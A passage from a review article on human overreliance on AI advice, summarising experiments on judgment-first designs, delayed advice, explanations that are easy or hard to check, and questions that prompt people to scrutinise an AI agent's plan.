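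Late access to the chatbot did not raise essay scores compared with having no chatbot, but it made the essays less one-sided. Zhi and colleagues measured this as the difference between the number of arguments on each side. With 30 minutes, the difference was 4.4 without the chatbot and 3.4 with late access, although both groups made about the same number of arguments. Eight of the 48 people with late access first argued only against the company's offer, then added an average of about two arguments in its favour. One participant read the documents, reached a decision and wrote the essay, then asked the chatbot whether the city should accept the offer, hoping to strengthen the argument. The chatbot listed points on both sides.

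Here, people who had already formed a view used the AI to correct for it. They could include the opposing arguments and keep their decision, so they did not have to admit a mistake. That may explain why they were more flexible than the veterinary radiologists, who could respond to the AI only by reversing an answer.

The experiment did not measure overreliance. The chatbot answered questions about documents, and in testing the researchers found no case where it misrepresented them. The results therefore concern anchoring on mostly sound but incomplete advice, and do not show how late access would affect people who receive wrong answers.

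### Ophthalmologists on the time cost

Lack of time was also the main objection among eye doctors at Aalborg University Hospital in Denmark, whom Bach, Nørgaard and colleagues (2023) interviewed and observed for *If I Had All the Time in the World*. The hospital screens people with diabetes for retinal damage and gives them results the same day, so a doctor has to finish each assessment within an hour of receiving the images. An AI system looks for two signs of damage, bleeding and tiny bulges in blood vessels, and colours each image green, yellow or red according to how many it finds.

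Doctors normally spent about 15 seconds on an image, but only about five when the system had marked all of a patient's images green. With ten images per patient, that saves more than a minute and a half, but it also means the colours determine how carefully a doctor looks. One doctor remembered a case where the system marked an image green despite a large tumour, because it does not check for tumours. Another, who was not sure what the colours meant, said they did not matter "unless it's all green", in which case he went through the images quickly.

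Bach and colleagues then built a prototype with three measures against anchoring and showed it to six ophthalmologists. The prototype hid the AI's results until the doctor had entered an assessment. A doctor who reported an abnormality also had to write down the reasons before seeing the AI's result. If the doctor found no abnormality but the AI did, the prototype displayed the AI's marks so that the doctor could reconsider.

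Three of the six doctors could not imagine the prototype improving their accuracy, because they thought their diagnoses were already about as good as they could be. The other three expected it to help but to slow them down. One said it would be the best way to work if she had "all the time in the world". Another thought it would be good to use periodically, to keep doctors thinking for themselves during hours of screening. They found the written reasons repetitive, since they already document their findings in the patient's record.

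These were opinions about a demonstration, and Bach and colleagues did not measure time or accuracy with the prototype. In the experiments that did measure time, answering first added a modest amount: almost none for the veterinary radiologists and about a minute per case for the physicians, or a minute and a half after the researchers excluded the six who had not followed the instructions. The veterinary radiologists still rated the AI much lower for speeding up their work when they had to answer first (2.5 out of 7, compared with 4.2).

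The Danish doctors could still be right about their own work. The veterinary radiologists had to answer the same 33 questions about every image whether or not they saw the AI's results first, so seeing them first gave little opportunity to skip anything. In Aalborg, the AI saves time because doctors look less carefully at images it has marked green. Recording a judgment first would remove that saving, and for a healthy patient the extra time would usually bring no benefit. A hospital would have to decide whether catching an occasional tumour or other disease that would otherwise be missed justifies the longer readings.

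Four of the six doctors thought the prompt to reconsider would be the most useful way to make sure they did not miss anything. It interrupts them only when the AI has found something they have not, so it takes little time in the many cases where both find nothing. However, it can feel like a correction, and it covers only the two signs the AI looks for, so it would not have revealed the tumour. To catch that, the hospital would still depend on a doctor examining the image properly before learning that it was green.

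## Delayed advice and advice on request

Delayed advice and advice on request require less of the user than recording a judgment first, but they leave researchers unsure what the user did before the advice appeared.

### What people might do while they wait

Buçinca and colleagues expected people to form a hypothesis during the 30-second wait in the 2021 meal experiment, but people may also get bored and do something else. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026) cites usability research in which attention drifts after about 10 seconds and people become likely to switch tasks at around 15, which is only halfway through the 30-second wait. A slow system may also seem to be working harder, which could make its answer more persuasive.

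These reactions should lead to different errors. People who have formed a good hypothesis should reject more wrong advice without rejecting much more right advice. People who are impressed by the AI's apparent effort should accept more advice, both right and wrong, and people who have stopped paying attention may respond to advice as they did before.

*A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy* (Park, Barber and colleagues, 2019) compared fast and slow algorithms that advised people on simple visual recognition tasks. When the algorithm was slow, participants followed good algorithms more and bad ones "somewhat less". In interviews, participants in the in-person study often said they used the wait to reflect on how they and the algorithm had made their estimates. Park's master's thesis, *Re-examining the role of time in human-algorithm interaction* (2020), reports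 the same finding, so it does not count as a replication.

The hypothesis account predicts this pattern, and no good advice is lost. But the pattern concerns good and bad algorithms, whereas overreliance usually means following the occasional mistake of an algorithm that is mostly right. A person can learn that an algorithm is poor and ignore it without examining any particular suggestion more closely.

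### More time after the advice appears

A designer can also show the advice at once and give people longer to move away from it. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested this as a remedy for anchoring. They described a person's judgment with a formula that, for a choice between two answers, amounts to

odds of an answer = (evidence from the case)^α × (evidence from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ.

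An ideal reasoner has exponents of 1, and a person anchored on the AI has a β above 1. Suppose a student's record favours failing a class by 3 to 1, and an AI that is right two-thirds of the time predicts a pass. With no prior leaning, an ideal reasoner puts the odds of failing at 3 × 1/2, or 1.5, and predicts a fail. A person with a β of 2 puts the odds at 3 × (1/2)², or 0.75, and follows the AI.

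In the first experiment, 47 people on Mechanical Turk predicted whether students would pass, using ten facts about each student, such as absences and past failures. After 15 practice questions, they answered 36 more for which they could see the AI's prediction. They had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per question, depending on the block, and could not move on early. On eight questions where the AI was correct, the researchers reversed its prediction.

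People disagreed with these reversed predictions 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted trend rises 15 percentage points over that range (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 27). On the other 28 questions, they disagreed about 10% of the time however long they had, so extra time did not make them reject the AI's advice in general.

However, the AI's published accuracy implies that about seven of those 28 predictions were also wrong. Extra time seems to have helped people reject the planted errors, where the facts pointed the other way, but there is no sign that it helped them reject the AI's natural errors. According to a pilot study, the 10-second limit was close to the minimum time people needed for the task, so the experiment may show the harm of rushing people more than the benefit of making them wait.

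Some of what Rastogi and colleagues measured as anchoring could also have been reasonable trust in a false claim. They told participants the AI was 85% accurate and chose practice questions on which it was that accurate, but it was right on only 58% of the final 36 questions. If the AI in the example above really had been 85% accurate, the odds of failing would have been about 0.5, and an ideal reasoner would have followed it.

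The second experiment tested whether it helps to give people more time on questions where the AI is least confident. If extra time improves decisions when the AI's confidence is low and harms them when it is high, the best policy is to allow as much time as possible on low-confidence questions and as little as possible on high-confidence ones. The researchers randomly assigned 479 people to five groups, each of which answered 40 questions. They gave participants three facts about each student that the AI did not have, so that people could sometimes know better than the AI.

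| Group | Time per question | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 25 seconds | 61.8% | 61.9% |
| AI, constant time | 17.5 seconds | 36.4% | 61.5% |
| AI, random time | 10 or 25 seconds | 36.2% | 61.1% |
| AI, time based on confidence | 25 seconds if low, 10 if high | 37.5% | 61.0% |
| AI, time based on confidence, with a label | 25 seconds if low, 10 if high | 43.8% | 61.9% |

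Extra time alone (25 seconds instead of 17.5) made people only about one point more accurate when the AI was wrong and unsure, while the trend in the first experiment suggested a gain of seven or eight. Accuracy improved clearly only when people also saw a label showing whether the AI's confidence was low or high, and they still did 18 points worse than people without AI. No group saw the label with constant time, so the label might have worked equally well without the longer wait.

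The overall scores barely differed. On the ten questions where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, people with the label scored about three-quarters of a question higher than the constant-time group, but they scored less than a fifth of a question higher overall. This suggests they lost most of the gain on the other questions, although differences this small may be due to chance.

Giving people more time without explaining why may even have backfired. In the group with confidence-based time but no label, people agreed with 84% of the AI's high-confidence predictions, compared with 88% in the constant-time group. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the AI looked worse than it was because the long pauses always came with its weakest predictions. If so, people were drawing conclusions about the AI from the timing.

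### Delays of 2, 9 and 20 seconds in a chatbot

Tan and colleagues examined those conclusions in a 2026 experiment with 240 adults in the United States who already used AI assistants. Each participant did three tasks with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Half did creation tasks, such as inventing a slogan, and half did advice tasks, such as improving a reply to a friend who was considering a career change. The chatbot's answer started to appear after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, depending on the group, and the rest of the text then appeared at the same speed for everyone.

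The delay had no significant effect on how participants used the chat. They sent about as many prompts with a 20-second delay as with a 2-second one, and they copied answers about as often. The type of task mattered more, as participants sent an average of 6.2 prompts for creation tasks and 5.1 for advice tasks. Questionnaire ratings of effort and frustration also did not differ significantly by delay, which suggests that a short wait adds little burden for users who have no deadline.

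The delay did change participants' opinion of the answers. On a seven-point scale, they rated the chatbot's thoughtfulness at 5.76 with a 2-second delay, 6.09 with 9 seconds and 6.11 with 20. They also rated it more useful with a 9-second delay than with a 2-second one (6.44 against 6.19). The same model wrote all the answers, so the delay itself probably made them seem better. Ratings of trust did not change significantly.

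Afterwards, 140 participants said they had noticed a delay and described how it had affected them. About 45% reported little or no effect, and 31% thought the AI had been thinking or processing. Only five (4%), all of whom had the 9-second delay, described using the time productively, for example to reread the instructions or plan their next question.

This result is much less encouraging than what Park and colleagues found in their interviews. The tasks may explain the difference. Someone judging an image can make her own estimate while the algorithm works, but someone who has just asked a chatbot for a slogan has handed over the task and has no answer of her own to compare with the chatbot's. The participants also wrote brief comments online, whereas an interviewer can ask what someone was thinking. Tan and colleagues did not measure whether people accepted wrong answers, so their experiment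 shows only that a delay can make advice look better without prompting much reflection.

### When slowness looks like effort and when it looks like failure

Other studies disagree on whether slow advice is more persuasive. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. In the first two, participants imagined working in university admissions or sales and read that a colleague or an algorithm had made a prediction either "immediately" or, for example, "after a long pause". They judged slow predictions more accurate than fast ones when they came from a colleague, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm. The effects for algorithms were small, at 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

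Participants took slowness as a sign of effort in both humans and algorithms. Efendić and colleagues explain the difference by suggesting that people consider prediction hard for humans, so effort suggests quality, but easy for algorithms, so effort adds nothing. In another of the studies, which used sports predictions and paid participants according to their results, people were also more willing to rely on fast algorithms than on slow ones.

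In *The Role of Response Time for Algorithm Aversion*, Lebedeva, Kornowicz and colleagues (2023) report a laboratory experiment with 116 students. Long response times were associated with less algorithm aversion (reluctance to use an algorithm's advice), both in tasks that called for fast thinking and in those that called for slow thinking.

People's beliefs about how hard a task is for an algorithm might reconcile some of these results. Efendić and colleagues reason that a slow response could raise people's opinion of an algorithm if people thought its task was hard. They mention image recognition as a task that is easy for humans but hard for algorithms. In the meal experiment, the message during the wait suggested that the program was doing image recognition, so the wait may have made the program's suggestions more convincing as well as giving people time to think. Tan and colleagues cite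 a study in which a similar message increased trust.

The message was also untrue, because the AI was simulated and had no image to process. Tan and colleagues warn that an artificial pause can deceive users into thinking a system has done reasoning that it hasn't. A designer could avoid this by telling users that the pause is there to give them time to think, which might also make them more likely to do so.

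Reactions to a delay may change with use. Efendić and colleagues found that when people saw only one speed, their opinion of a slow algorithm fell as they gained experience with it. Users who take a delay as a sign of careful processing in a 15-minute study could see it as a fault after a month.

### Hiding the advice or only the explanation

Asking for advice takes effort too, and a delay makes asking more burdensome. Some participants in the 2026 chatbot experiment said they had put more into each prompt to avoid waiting again, although the number of prompts in the logs did not fall overall. If this effort deters people from asking, they miss whatever the interface hides until they ask.

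The 2021 design hid the suggestion and its explanation until the person asked for them. Earlier research had found that people may resist unsolicited advice that contradicts their first idea, and Buçinca and colleagues hoped that waiting for a request would avoid this resistance, called reactance. The design might therefore help people accept good advice as well as question bad advice.

An interface that shows the suggestion and hides only the explanation is hardly cognitive forcing, because users can accept the suggestion without clicking. In the rice and beans example, a woman using it can read "replace the beans" and do so at once. In the 2021 design, she has to choose an ingredient herself unless she clicks to see the suggestion.

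Hiding the explanation could raise or lower overreliance. The user would miss a clue to the mistake, because she would not see that rice is missing from the list of recognised ingredients, but she would also not see the precise figures that make the program look competent. If people treat explanations mainly as a sign of competence, as Buçinca and colleagues suspect, overreliance could fall even if nobody opened them. The 2021 results cannot show which effect is larger, because users in that design never saw a suggestion without an explanation.

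### Who asks, and what the others miss

A person who never asks for advice avoids wrong suggestions but also misses right ones. In the meal experiment, people without AI found the carbohydrate source 41 percentage points more often than people with AI when the advice would have been wrong, and about 32 points less often when it would have been right. Suppose a user answers 12 questions, three of which have wrong advice, and leaves the advice hidden on a random half of the 12. On average, she avoids 1.5 wrong suggestions and misses 4.5 right ones. At the experiment's rates, she would gain about 0.6 of a correct answer and lose about 1.4, even though her overreliance has fallen by half.

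When AI advice is available on request, people would do better if they asked for it only when they needed help. This depends on how well they know the limits of their knowledge, because people who are confidently wrong see no reason to ask.

People who ask for advice may also differ from those who don't. People high in need for cognition tend to seek out more information, so they may be more likely to open an explanation and check it. But some people may ask to avoid thinking, since clicking a button is the easiest way to get an answer. People who enjoy thinking are also not necessarily more sceptical. In the meal experiment, the group high in need for cognition followed more wrong suggestions with the simple interfaces than the low group did.

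When users choose whether to open an explanation, it is misleading to compare those who open it with those who do not. Imagine 100 users who each see one wrong suggestion with the explanation behind a button. Forty are careful and follow wrong advice 25% of the time. The other 60 are in a hurry and follow it 75% of the time. Reading the explanation changes nobody's decision. If 30 of the careful users and six of the hurried ones open it, overreliance is 33% among those who opened it and 67% among those who did not, so the explanation wrongly appears to halve overreliance.

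The same person may also open explanations more often on some questions than on others. She is most likely to open one when a suggestion already looks odd to her, and she might have rejected that suggestion anyway. Comparing each person's answers with and without opening the explanation would therefore not remove the problem.

Random assignment prevents bias from differences between people who ask for advice and people who don't, provided that researchers compare everyone who had the button, including those who never clicked it, with everyone who saw the advice or explanation immediately. The 2021 experiment assigned its designs at random, so selection among those who asked does not in itself bias its comparison of forcing with the simple interfaces. But this comparison gives only the total effect of the design, which combines the effect of better checking with the effect of not seeing the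 advice.

To tell whether the button changes people's decisions or only separates users who already differed, researchers would need to record every click and score decisions separately for right and wrong advice. They could also give each participant some questions with everything visible before introducing the button. If the people who later clicked had already been rejecting more wrong suggestions, the difference between users would have existed before the button was introduced.

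## Explanations that are easy to check, incomplete or given without an answer

A button or a delay changes when people see an explanation, but the explanation's content also matters, because some explanations take much less work to check than others. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people follow wrong advice when checking it seems to take more effort than it is worth. An explanation that makes the advice easy enough to check should therefore reduce overreliance without any forcing.

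### Accepting advice to save effort

The theory adapts a cost-benefit model from behavioural economics. Someone with an AI adviser can engage with the task, by solving it herself or checking the AI's answer, or she can rely on the AI. She weighs what each strategy requires, such as time and mental effort, against its benefits, such as money or professional accomplishment, and chooses the one that seems more worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues think people do this subconsciously.

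The paper describes the model in words, but it can also be written as a simple inequality. Suppose the AI is right with probability *p*, a correct answer is worth *R*, and checking takes effort worth *c* and always reveals the right answer. Relying on the AI is worth *pR* on average and checking is worth *R* − *c*, so checking is worthwhile only if (1 − *p*)*R* is greater than *c*. If a correct answer earns 50 cents, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort when the AI is right 80% of the time, but only up to 1 cent when it is right 98% of the time.

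In this model, an explanation helps only if it lowers *c*. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspect that many earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because reading one took about as much effort as doing the task. They include the 2021 meal experiment among these, although nobody measured how much effort either took.

### Mazes of three sizes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits could be reached from the start. The mazes were grids of 10 × 10, 25 × 25 or 50 × 50 squares. A simulated AI named an exit. Its accuracy was usually 80%, close to the 83.5% that people scored alone in pilot studies.

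Some participants saw only the AI's answer. Others also saw its route, either as a highlighted line on the maze or as written directions ("left, up, right"). When the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall. Participants who saw the highlighted route only had to look for where the line crossed a wall, while those with written directions had to trace each step on the maze.

The table shows how overreliance changed. The published estimates are too large to be differences between proportions and are probably log-odds. On that scale, a change of −1.74 would lower the share of wrong suggestions a person follows from 50% to about 15%, and a change of −0.93 would lower it to 28%.

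| Comparison | Maze | Change in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highlighted route instead of no explanation | Easy | −0.16 | −2.17 to 1.68 |
| | Medium | −0.92 | −2.08 to 0.31 |
| | Hard | −1.74 | −2.76 to −0.89 |
| Highlighted route instead of written directions | Medium | −1.63 | −2.78 to −0.56 |
| | Hard | −1.63 | −2.57 to −0.69 |
| Bonus of 50 cents per correct maze instead of 1 cent | Hard | −0.93 | −1.46 to −0.41 |
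| Highlighted route instead of no explanation, with bonuses | Hard | −2.47 | −3.36 to −1.72 |

Highlighting the route clearly reduced overreliance in the hard mazes, and a later study with 114 new participants confirmed this. Highlighting also made people more accurate in those mazes, so they gained more from rejecting bad advice than they lost from rejecting good advice. Written directions did no better than showing the answer alone. Raising the bonus fiftyfold also reduced overreliance, but apparently less than highlighting the route did.

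In a small exploratory study, the researchers made the AI's errors even more obvious by turning the highlighted line blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 participants who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion. Fifteen people are too few to establish that overreliance would always disappear, but the result suggests that people rarely accept advice they can see is wrong.

The last study measured how much pay 76 participants would give up for an explanation. They chose between doing the task without an explanation for 100 credits and doing it with one for less. The pay for the version with an explanation fell each time they chose it and rose each time they declined it. After five choices, the highlighted route was worth 19 credits more to them than the written directions (95% interval 10 to 28), or about two cents. It was also worth 17 credits more in medium mazes than in easy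 ones. Participants evidently valued the easier explanation, but they may have wanted it to finish sooner rather than to check the AI.

### How far the maze results extend

Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* concludes that simple explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard but not when it is easy. The evidence that they don't reduce it on easy tasks is weak. By a rough calculation from the published intervals, the difference between the effects in hard and easy mazes is 1.6 (interval −0.6 to 3.7), and between hard and medium mazes it is 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3). Explanations may help more with harder tasks, but the data are also compatible with no difference.

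The easy mazes also left little overreliance to reduce. Without explanations, the odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 50 times lower in easy mazes than in medium ones. Even if people had followed half of the wrong suggestions in the medium mazes, they would have followed only about 2% of them in the easy ones.

Zhang (2024) reports the opposite pattern from an experiment with explanations that showed which features had influenced the AI. These explanations reduced overreliance for easy decisions but not for difficult ones. The cost-benefit account can explain this result if a list of features does little to simplify a difficult decision. The important factor would then be how much the explanation reduces the effort of checking, not how hard the task is.

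Few explanations reduce the work of checking an answer as much as a highlighted route through a maze. If the line reaches the exit without crossing a wall, the answer must be right. A list of symptoms or ingredients doesn't prove the answer, because every item can be true while the conclusion is wrong. Vasconcelos and colleagues also made sure that every explanation showed the AI's route accurately, which real systems cannot guarantee.

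They first tried to test similar hypotheses with questions about Wikipedia passages, in which the AI highlighted the text supporting its answer. They stopped those two studies early because the effects did not appear to be large, and did not report the results. They thought the "hard" version was not hard enough because five paragraphs were nearly as easy to skim as one. This is plausible, and many participants described skimming or searching. But the published support for the theory comes entirely from a task chosen after another had failed to show the expected effect.

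### Explanations with parts missing

If people overrely because they do not think hard enough, explanations with gaps might help by making them work out the rest. In 2025, De Jong and colleagues tested such partial explanations on two tasks, finding shortest paths (264 participants) and correcting text (210 participants). Partial explanations reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

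This result counts against the idea that withholding information always helps. If the effort of filling the gaps had protected people from wrong advice, partial explanations should have worked better than full ones. The cost-benefit account predicts the order de Jong and colleagues found, because a partial explanation removes some of the work of checking and a full one removes more.

The result does not show that hiding the suggestion itself is a mistake, since people cannot copy an answer they have not seen.

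An incomplete explanation can also help people notice an AI's error. In another version of the maze task, the highlighted line stopped at the wall that the AI had wrongly crossed. The 16 people who saw this version followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw no explanation. They did at least as well as people who saw the whole route, although the comparison is imprecise. The point where the line stopped showed them the error, and the rest of the route would not have helped them.

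People high in need for cognition benefited more from explanations in the experiments by de Jong and colleagues. In *Open Questions Towards Skill Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) groups this finding with the 2021 one as evidence that support for reflection works better for some users than for others. In the hard mazes of the maze studies, however, need for cognition made no clear difference to the effect of explanations. In the medium mazes, an exploratory analysis suggested that explanations helped people high in need for cognition less. Perhaps those people were already checking the AI's answers, so an easy explanation added less.

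### An explanation without a recommendation

A designer can also give people the whole explanation but no answer. In *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, Gajos and Mamykina (2022) tested this design by studying incidental learning, the knowledge people pick up while doing something else. They reasoned that people who think about an explanation should remember some of it, so learning can indirectly measure thinking.

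Participants compared two meals and decided which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are high in fat. Participants saw three questions about each fact, with different meals. They answered the first without help, the second with one of the designs being compared, and the third without help again. With the explanation-only design, the AI mentioned the avocados but left participants to work out which meal to choose.

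Gajos and Mamykina scored improvement as a share of what was possible. If a person's accuracy rises from *a* to *b*, the score is (*b* − *a*)/(1 − *a*), so a rise from 60% to 70% counts as 0.25. If accuracy falls, the score is (*b* − *a*)/*a*, which is negative. The table gives the average improvement on the second question for each fact, which participants answered with AI help, and on the third, which they answered without it. The comparison columns cover facts for which participants got no AI help and learned only whether their answer was right.

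| Design | Participants | With AI help | Comparison | Afterwards, without AI | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Judgment first | 268 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three designs helped people while the AI was available, but people learned significantly more than in the comparison only when they saw an explanation without a recommendation. A replication of that experiment supported the same conclusions. People given no recommendation improved at least as much during the task as people given one, although the two designs were tested in separate experiments. The inference was short, since anyone who reads that avocados are fatty can look for the meal that contains them. Leaving out the recommendation might reduce accuracy more when the inference is harder.

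Differences between the experiments could explain part of the gap in learning. Most participants in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers, while most in the third were paid workers from Mechanical Turk. The replication used only volunteers, so the difference in recruitment is a less likely explanation. Arrows on the screen also pointed to the explanation in the explanation-only design and to the recommended meal in the others. Participants may have read the explanation partly because the arrows pointed to it.

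Judgment first did not produce learning, which casts some doubt on the idea that forcing makes people engage with explanations, as Buçinca and colleagues intended. In this experiment, people often corrected their answers after seeing the AI's recommendation, yet they learned no more from it than from being told "correct" or "not quite". Gajos and Mamykina suggest that judgment first may reduce overreliance by making people reflect on their own knowledge rather than on what the AI tells them.

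People can still learn when they answer first. On other questions, participants answered, then read the same kind of explanation and were told whether they had been right, and their later scores improved by 0.32 to 0.35. They may have paid more attention to this feedback because they knew it was accurate, whereas the researchers had told them that the AI was usually but not always right.

The AI was always right in these experiments, so they did not test overreliance. Without a recommendation, people cannot copy a wrong answer, but they could still infer one from a misleading explanation. People with a high need for cognition learned more from the explanation-only design than people with a low need (0.39 against 0.26, *p* = 0.02).

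### Explanations that anticipate a mistake

People can learn from an explanation even when it comes with a recommendation, if it addresses something they have probably misunderstood. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary explanations, which list the reasons for the AI's choice, with contrastive ones, which explain why that choice is better than a particular alternative.

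Participants chose the best of seven exercises for fictional people. One was Natalie, a 62-year-old retiree who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommends pilates. An ordinary explanation describes how pilates suits her fitness, goals and preferences. The contrastive explanation compares pilates with resistance training, which may build more muscle but does less for flexibility.

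To produce such explanations, the researchers needed to predict what a person would choose. They scored each exercise with a weighted sum of how well it matched someone's fitness, goals and preferences. They estimated one set of weights from an exercise scientist's choices and another from laypeople's choices. They used the lay weights to predict the person's choice, then multiplied each difference between that exercise and the AI's choice by the corresponding expert weight to find where the AI's choice was better or worse. A language model turned the result into sentences.

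In the experiment, 628 people each answered five questions without help, then 14 using one design, then five more without help. In the judgment-first design, people chose an exercise and then read why the AI's choice was better or, if the AI agreed, why their choice was good. Learning here means accuracy on the final five questions, adjusted for accuracy on the first five.

| | Learning | Accuracy with AI | Overreliance |
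|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 32% | – | – |
| Ordinary explanation | 39% | 58% | 58% |
| Contrastive, predicted human choice | 47% | 56% | 58% |
| Contrastive, judgment first | 43% | 57% | 59% |

People learned significantly more from contrastive explanations based on a predicted choice than from ordinary ones (*p* = 0.02), with no significant loss of accuracy during the task. The researchers tested skills only immediately afterwards, so the gain may not last. When people made their own judgment first, the AI could respond to their actual choice, but the amount they learned fell between the other two conditions and did not differ significantly from either.

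People who had to answer first also felt less competent, less free to choose and less connected to the AI than people who saw the same kind of explanation at once. The two groups' ratings of mental demand did not differ significantly, so extra effort is probably not the main reason for the lower ratings. Buçinca and colleagues had expected people to feel micromanaged by an AI that criticised each decision after they made it.

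None of the explanations reduced overreliance, and neither did having people make their own choice first. The researchers suggest that an explanation of why a person's choice is inferior may be persuasive enough to cancel the benefit of choosing first. The experiment cannot confirm this because it had no group that chose first and then saw an ordinary explanation.

Another possible explanation is the type of error. When the simulated AI was wrong, it recommended the exercise that the lay model predicted as the most likely human mistake. Many participants would have made the same mistake themselves, so answering first would not have revealed a disagreement with the AI. In the meal experiment, by contrast, the AI overlooked a food that many people would have chosen on their own.

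A related weakness of the contrastive design that predicted people's choices was that whenever the AI's recommendation was wrong, the alternative on the screen was wrong too. People could learn why pilates was better than resistance training without considering a third option, such as swimming.

Need for cognition made no significant difference to how much people learned from contrastive explanations. Open-minded thinking, a tendency to look for evidence against one's own views, seemed to matter. When the explanations used predicted human choices, people who scored high on open-minded thinking reached 52% on the final questions, compared with 42% for people who scored low.

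### When advice is hard to check

The cost-benefit and dual-process accounts differ mainly in what they predict for advice that is hard to check. In the dual-process account, people accept advice too quickly, without starting to think, and forcing interrupts them. A forced pause should therefore help whenever they have the knowledge to find the error. In the cost-benefit account, people avoid checking because it takes too much effort, so a pause should do little, because checking still takes that effort when the pause ends.

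The limited evidence from hard-to-check tasks fits the cost-benefit account somewhat better. In the 2026 test on mental health emergencies, forcing did not reduce the effect of biased advice. In Ghosh and colleagues' study of AI plans for writing tasks, the only significant difference in overreliance was between two types of question. However, both experiments could have missed modest effects.

The meal experiment is harder to explain with the cost-benefit account, because forcing reduced overreliance there without changing the explanations or the pay. Vasconcelos and colleagues propose that forcing makes it harder to rely on the AI. That fits advice on request, where a user has to click to see the suggestion before she can copy it. It fits delayed advice less well, because the user has to wait whether or not she thinks, and once the suggestion appears, accepting it is as easy as before.

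A better defence is that forcing makes thinking less of a burden. A person who has to wait 30 seconds may lose no time by studying the plate, and a person who has already chosen an ingredient only needs to compare it with the AI's. But if researchers decide how a design changed that burden only after seeing whether it worked, the theory can explain almost any result. They would need to measure the burden of checking in advance, for example by timing how long people take to verify a suggestion.

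The dual-process account also has difficulties. It can explain why a larger bonus reduced overreliance, since money can motivate slow thinking, but not why full explanations worked better than partial ones. The lack of learning when people judged first also suggests that forcing does not reliably make them process the AI's reasons. Neither account easily explains why contrastive explanations taught people more about exercise without helping them reject bad recommendations, unless the explanations made it easier to compare two options but no easier to find a third.

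An experiment that varied both forcing and pay could distinguish between the two accounts. If forcing works by interrupting a habit, it should reduce overreliance even when a correct answer earns one cent. If people are weighing effort against reward, forcing should reduce overreliance only slightly at one cent and more at 50 cents. The maze studies varied pay but did not include forcing, and the meal experiment tested forcing with the same pay for everyone.

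## Questions about the AI's plan in writing tasks

Mistakes in a long piece of AI writing are harder to spot than mistakes in a route through a maze, which visibly cross a wall. Some AI tools now show users a plan before the text, and six planned steps are much quicker to read than a 500-word report. But *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025) reports that some people who were supposed to correct an AI agent's plan did not notice the errors in it. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that focusing on an agent's steps gave people useful context but could also justify overreliance.

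Ghosh and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to such plans by asking people short questions about them. They compared two kinds of question, each meant to exercise a different skill from psychologist Diane Halpern's list of reasoning skills. Assumptions questions target argument analysis, which includes finding the premises behind a proposal. What-if questions target hypothesis testing, which means imagining alternatives and working out their consequences.

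### An example of each kind of question

In one task, the participant was preparing a report for the designers of a productivity app, based on dozens of user reviews. Many reviewers complained that notes did not sync and reminders disappeared. The fifth of the AI's six planned steps was to emphasise common positives, a fault the researchers had planted. The AI's draft therefore praised the app and mentioned only "minor friction points".

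Participants given assumptions questions opened at least one step of the AI's plan and ticked the assumptions they thought lay behind it, or wrote their own. One option for the fifth step was that highlighting positives keeps up the team's confidence "and that is most important". Participants given what-if questions chose the most critical step in the plan and described in a few words what would happen if that step failed or changed. Neither kind of question had a correct answer.

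### Tasks and scoring

The experiment had 214 participants from the United Kingdom and the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. One group answered assumptions questions, one answered what-if questions, one answered both and one answered neither. Each person did five writing tasks in about an hour, starting with a short warm-up. They saw the AI's plan and draft, rated from 1 to 5 how ready these were to use, answered any questions, rated them again and wrote feedback, which could earn them a bonus if it was good.

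Even the group that got no questions had to judge each draft twice and comment on it. Most software requires less of its users, so the questions may have looked less useful than they would be in an ordinary interface.

Ghosh and colleagues defined overreliance by what people wrote in their feedback, because a draft has no single answer to follow or reject. Three of the five plans contained a planted fault that carried over into the draft. Besides the one-sided report, a summary of a council meeting left out the action items, and a news summary for the Anne Frank House included irrelevant material about the importance of her diary. Accepting one of these drafts despite its fault counted as overreliance, and rejecting either of the other two counted as underreliance.

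This definition depends on the researchers' own list of faults. They treated a persuasive essay for a health ministry as free of errors, but it cites a study by the name of the text file that contained the participants' facts. Someone who reasonably objected to this citation could have been counted as underreliant.

The test also favours forcing because three out of five drafts have faults. At that rate, a one-point fall in overreliance improves overall accuracy unless underreliance rises by at least 1.5 points. If most plans were sound, a much smaller rise would cancel the gain.

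### Effects on judgments, load and helpfulness

The table lists every statistically significant difference between groups in the main comparisons. The effects are all fairly small, as measured by Cramér's *V* and *r*, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one.

| Outcome | Significant differences | Effect size |
|---|---|---|
| Revised the readiness rating | Assumptions more often than no questions | *V* = 0.12 |
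| | Assumptions more often than what-if | *V* = 0.12 |
| Accuracy of feedback | Assumptions higher than what-if | *V* = 0.12 |
| Overreliance | Assumptions lower than what-if | *V* = 0.19 |
| Underreliance | None | – |
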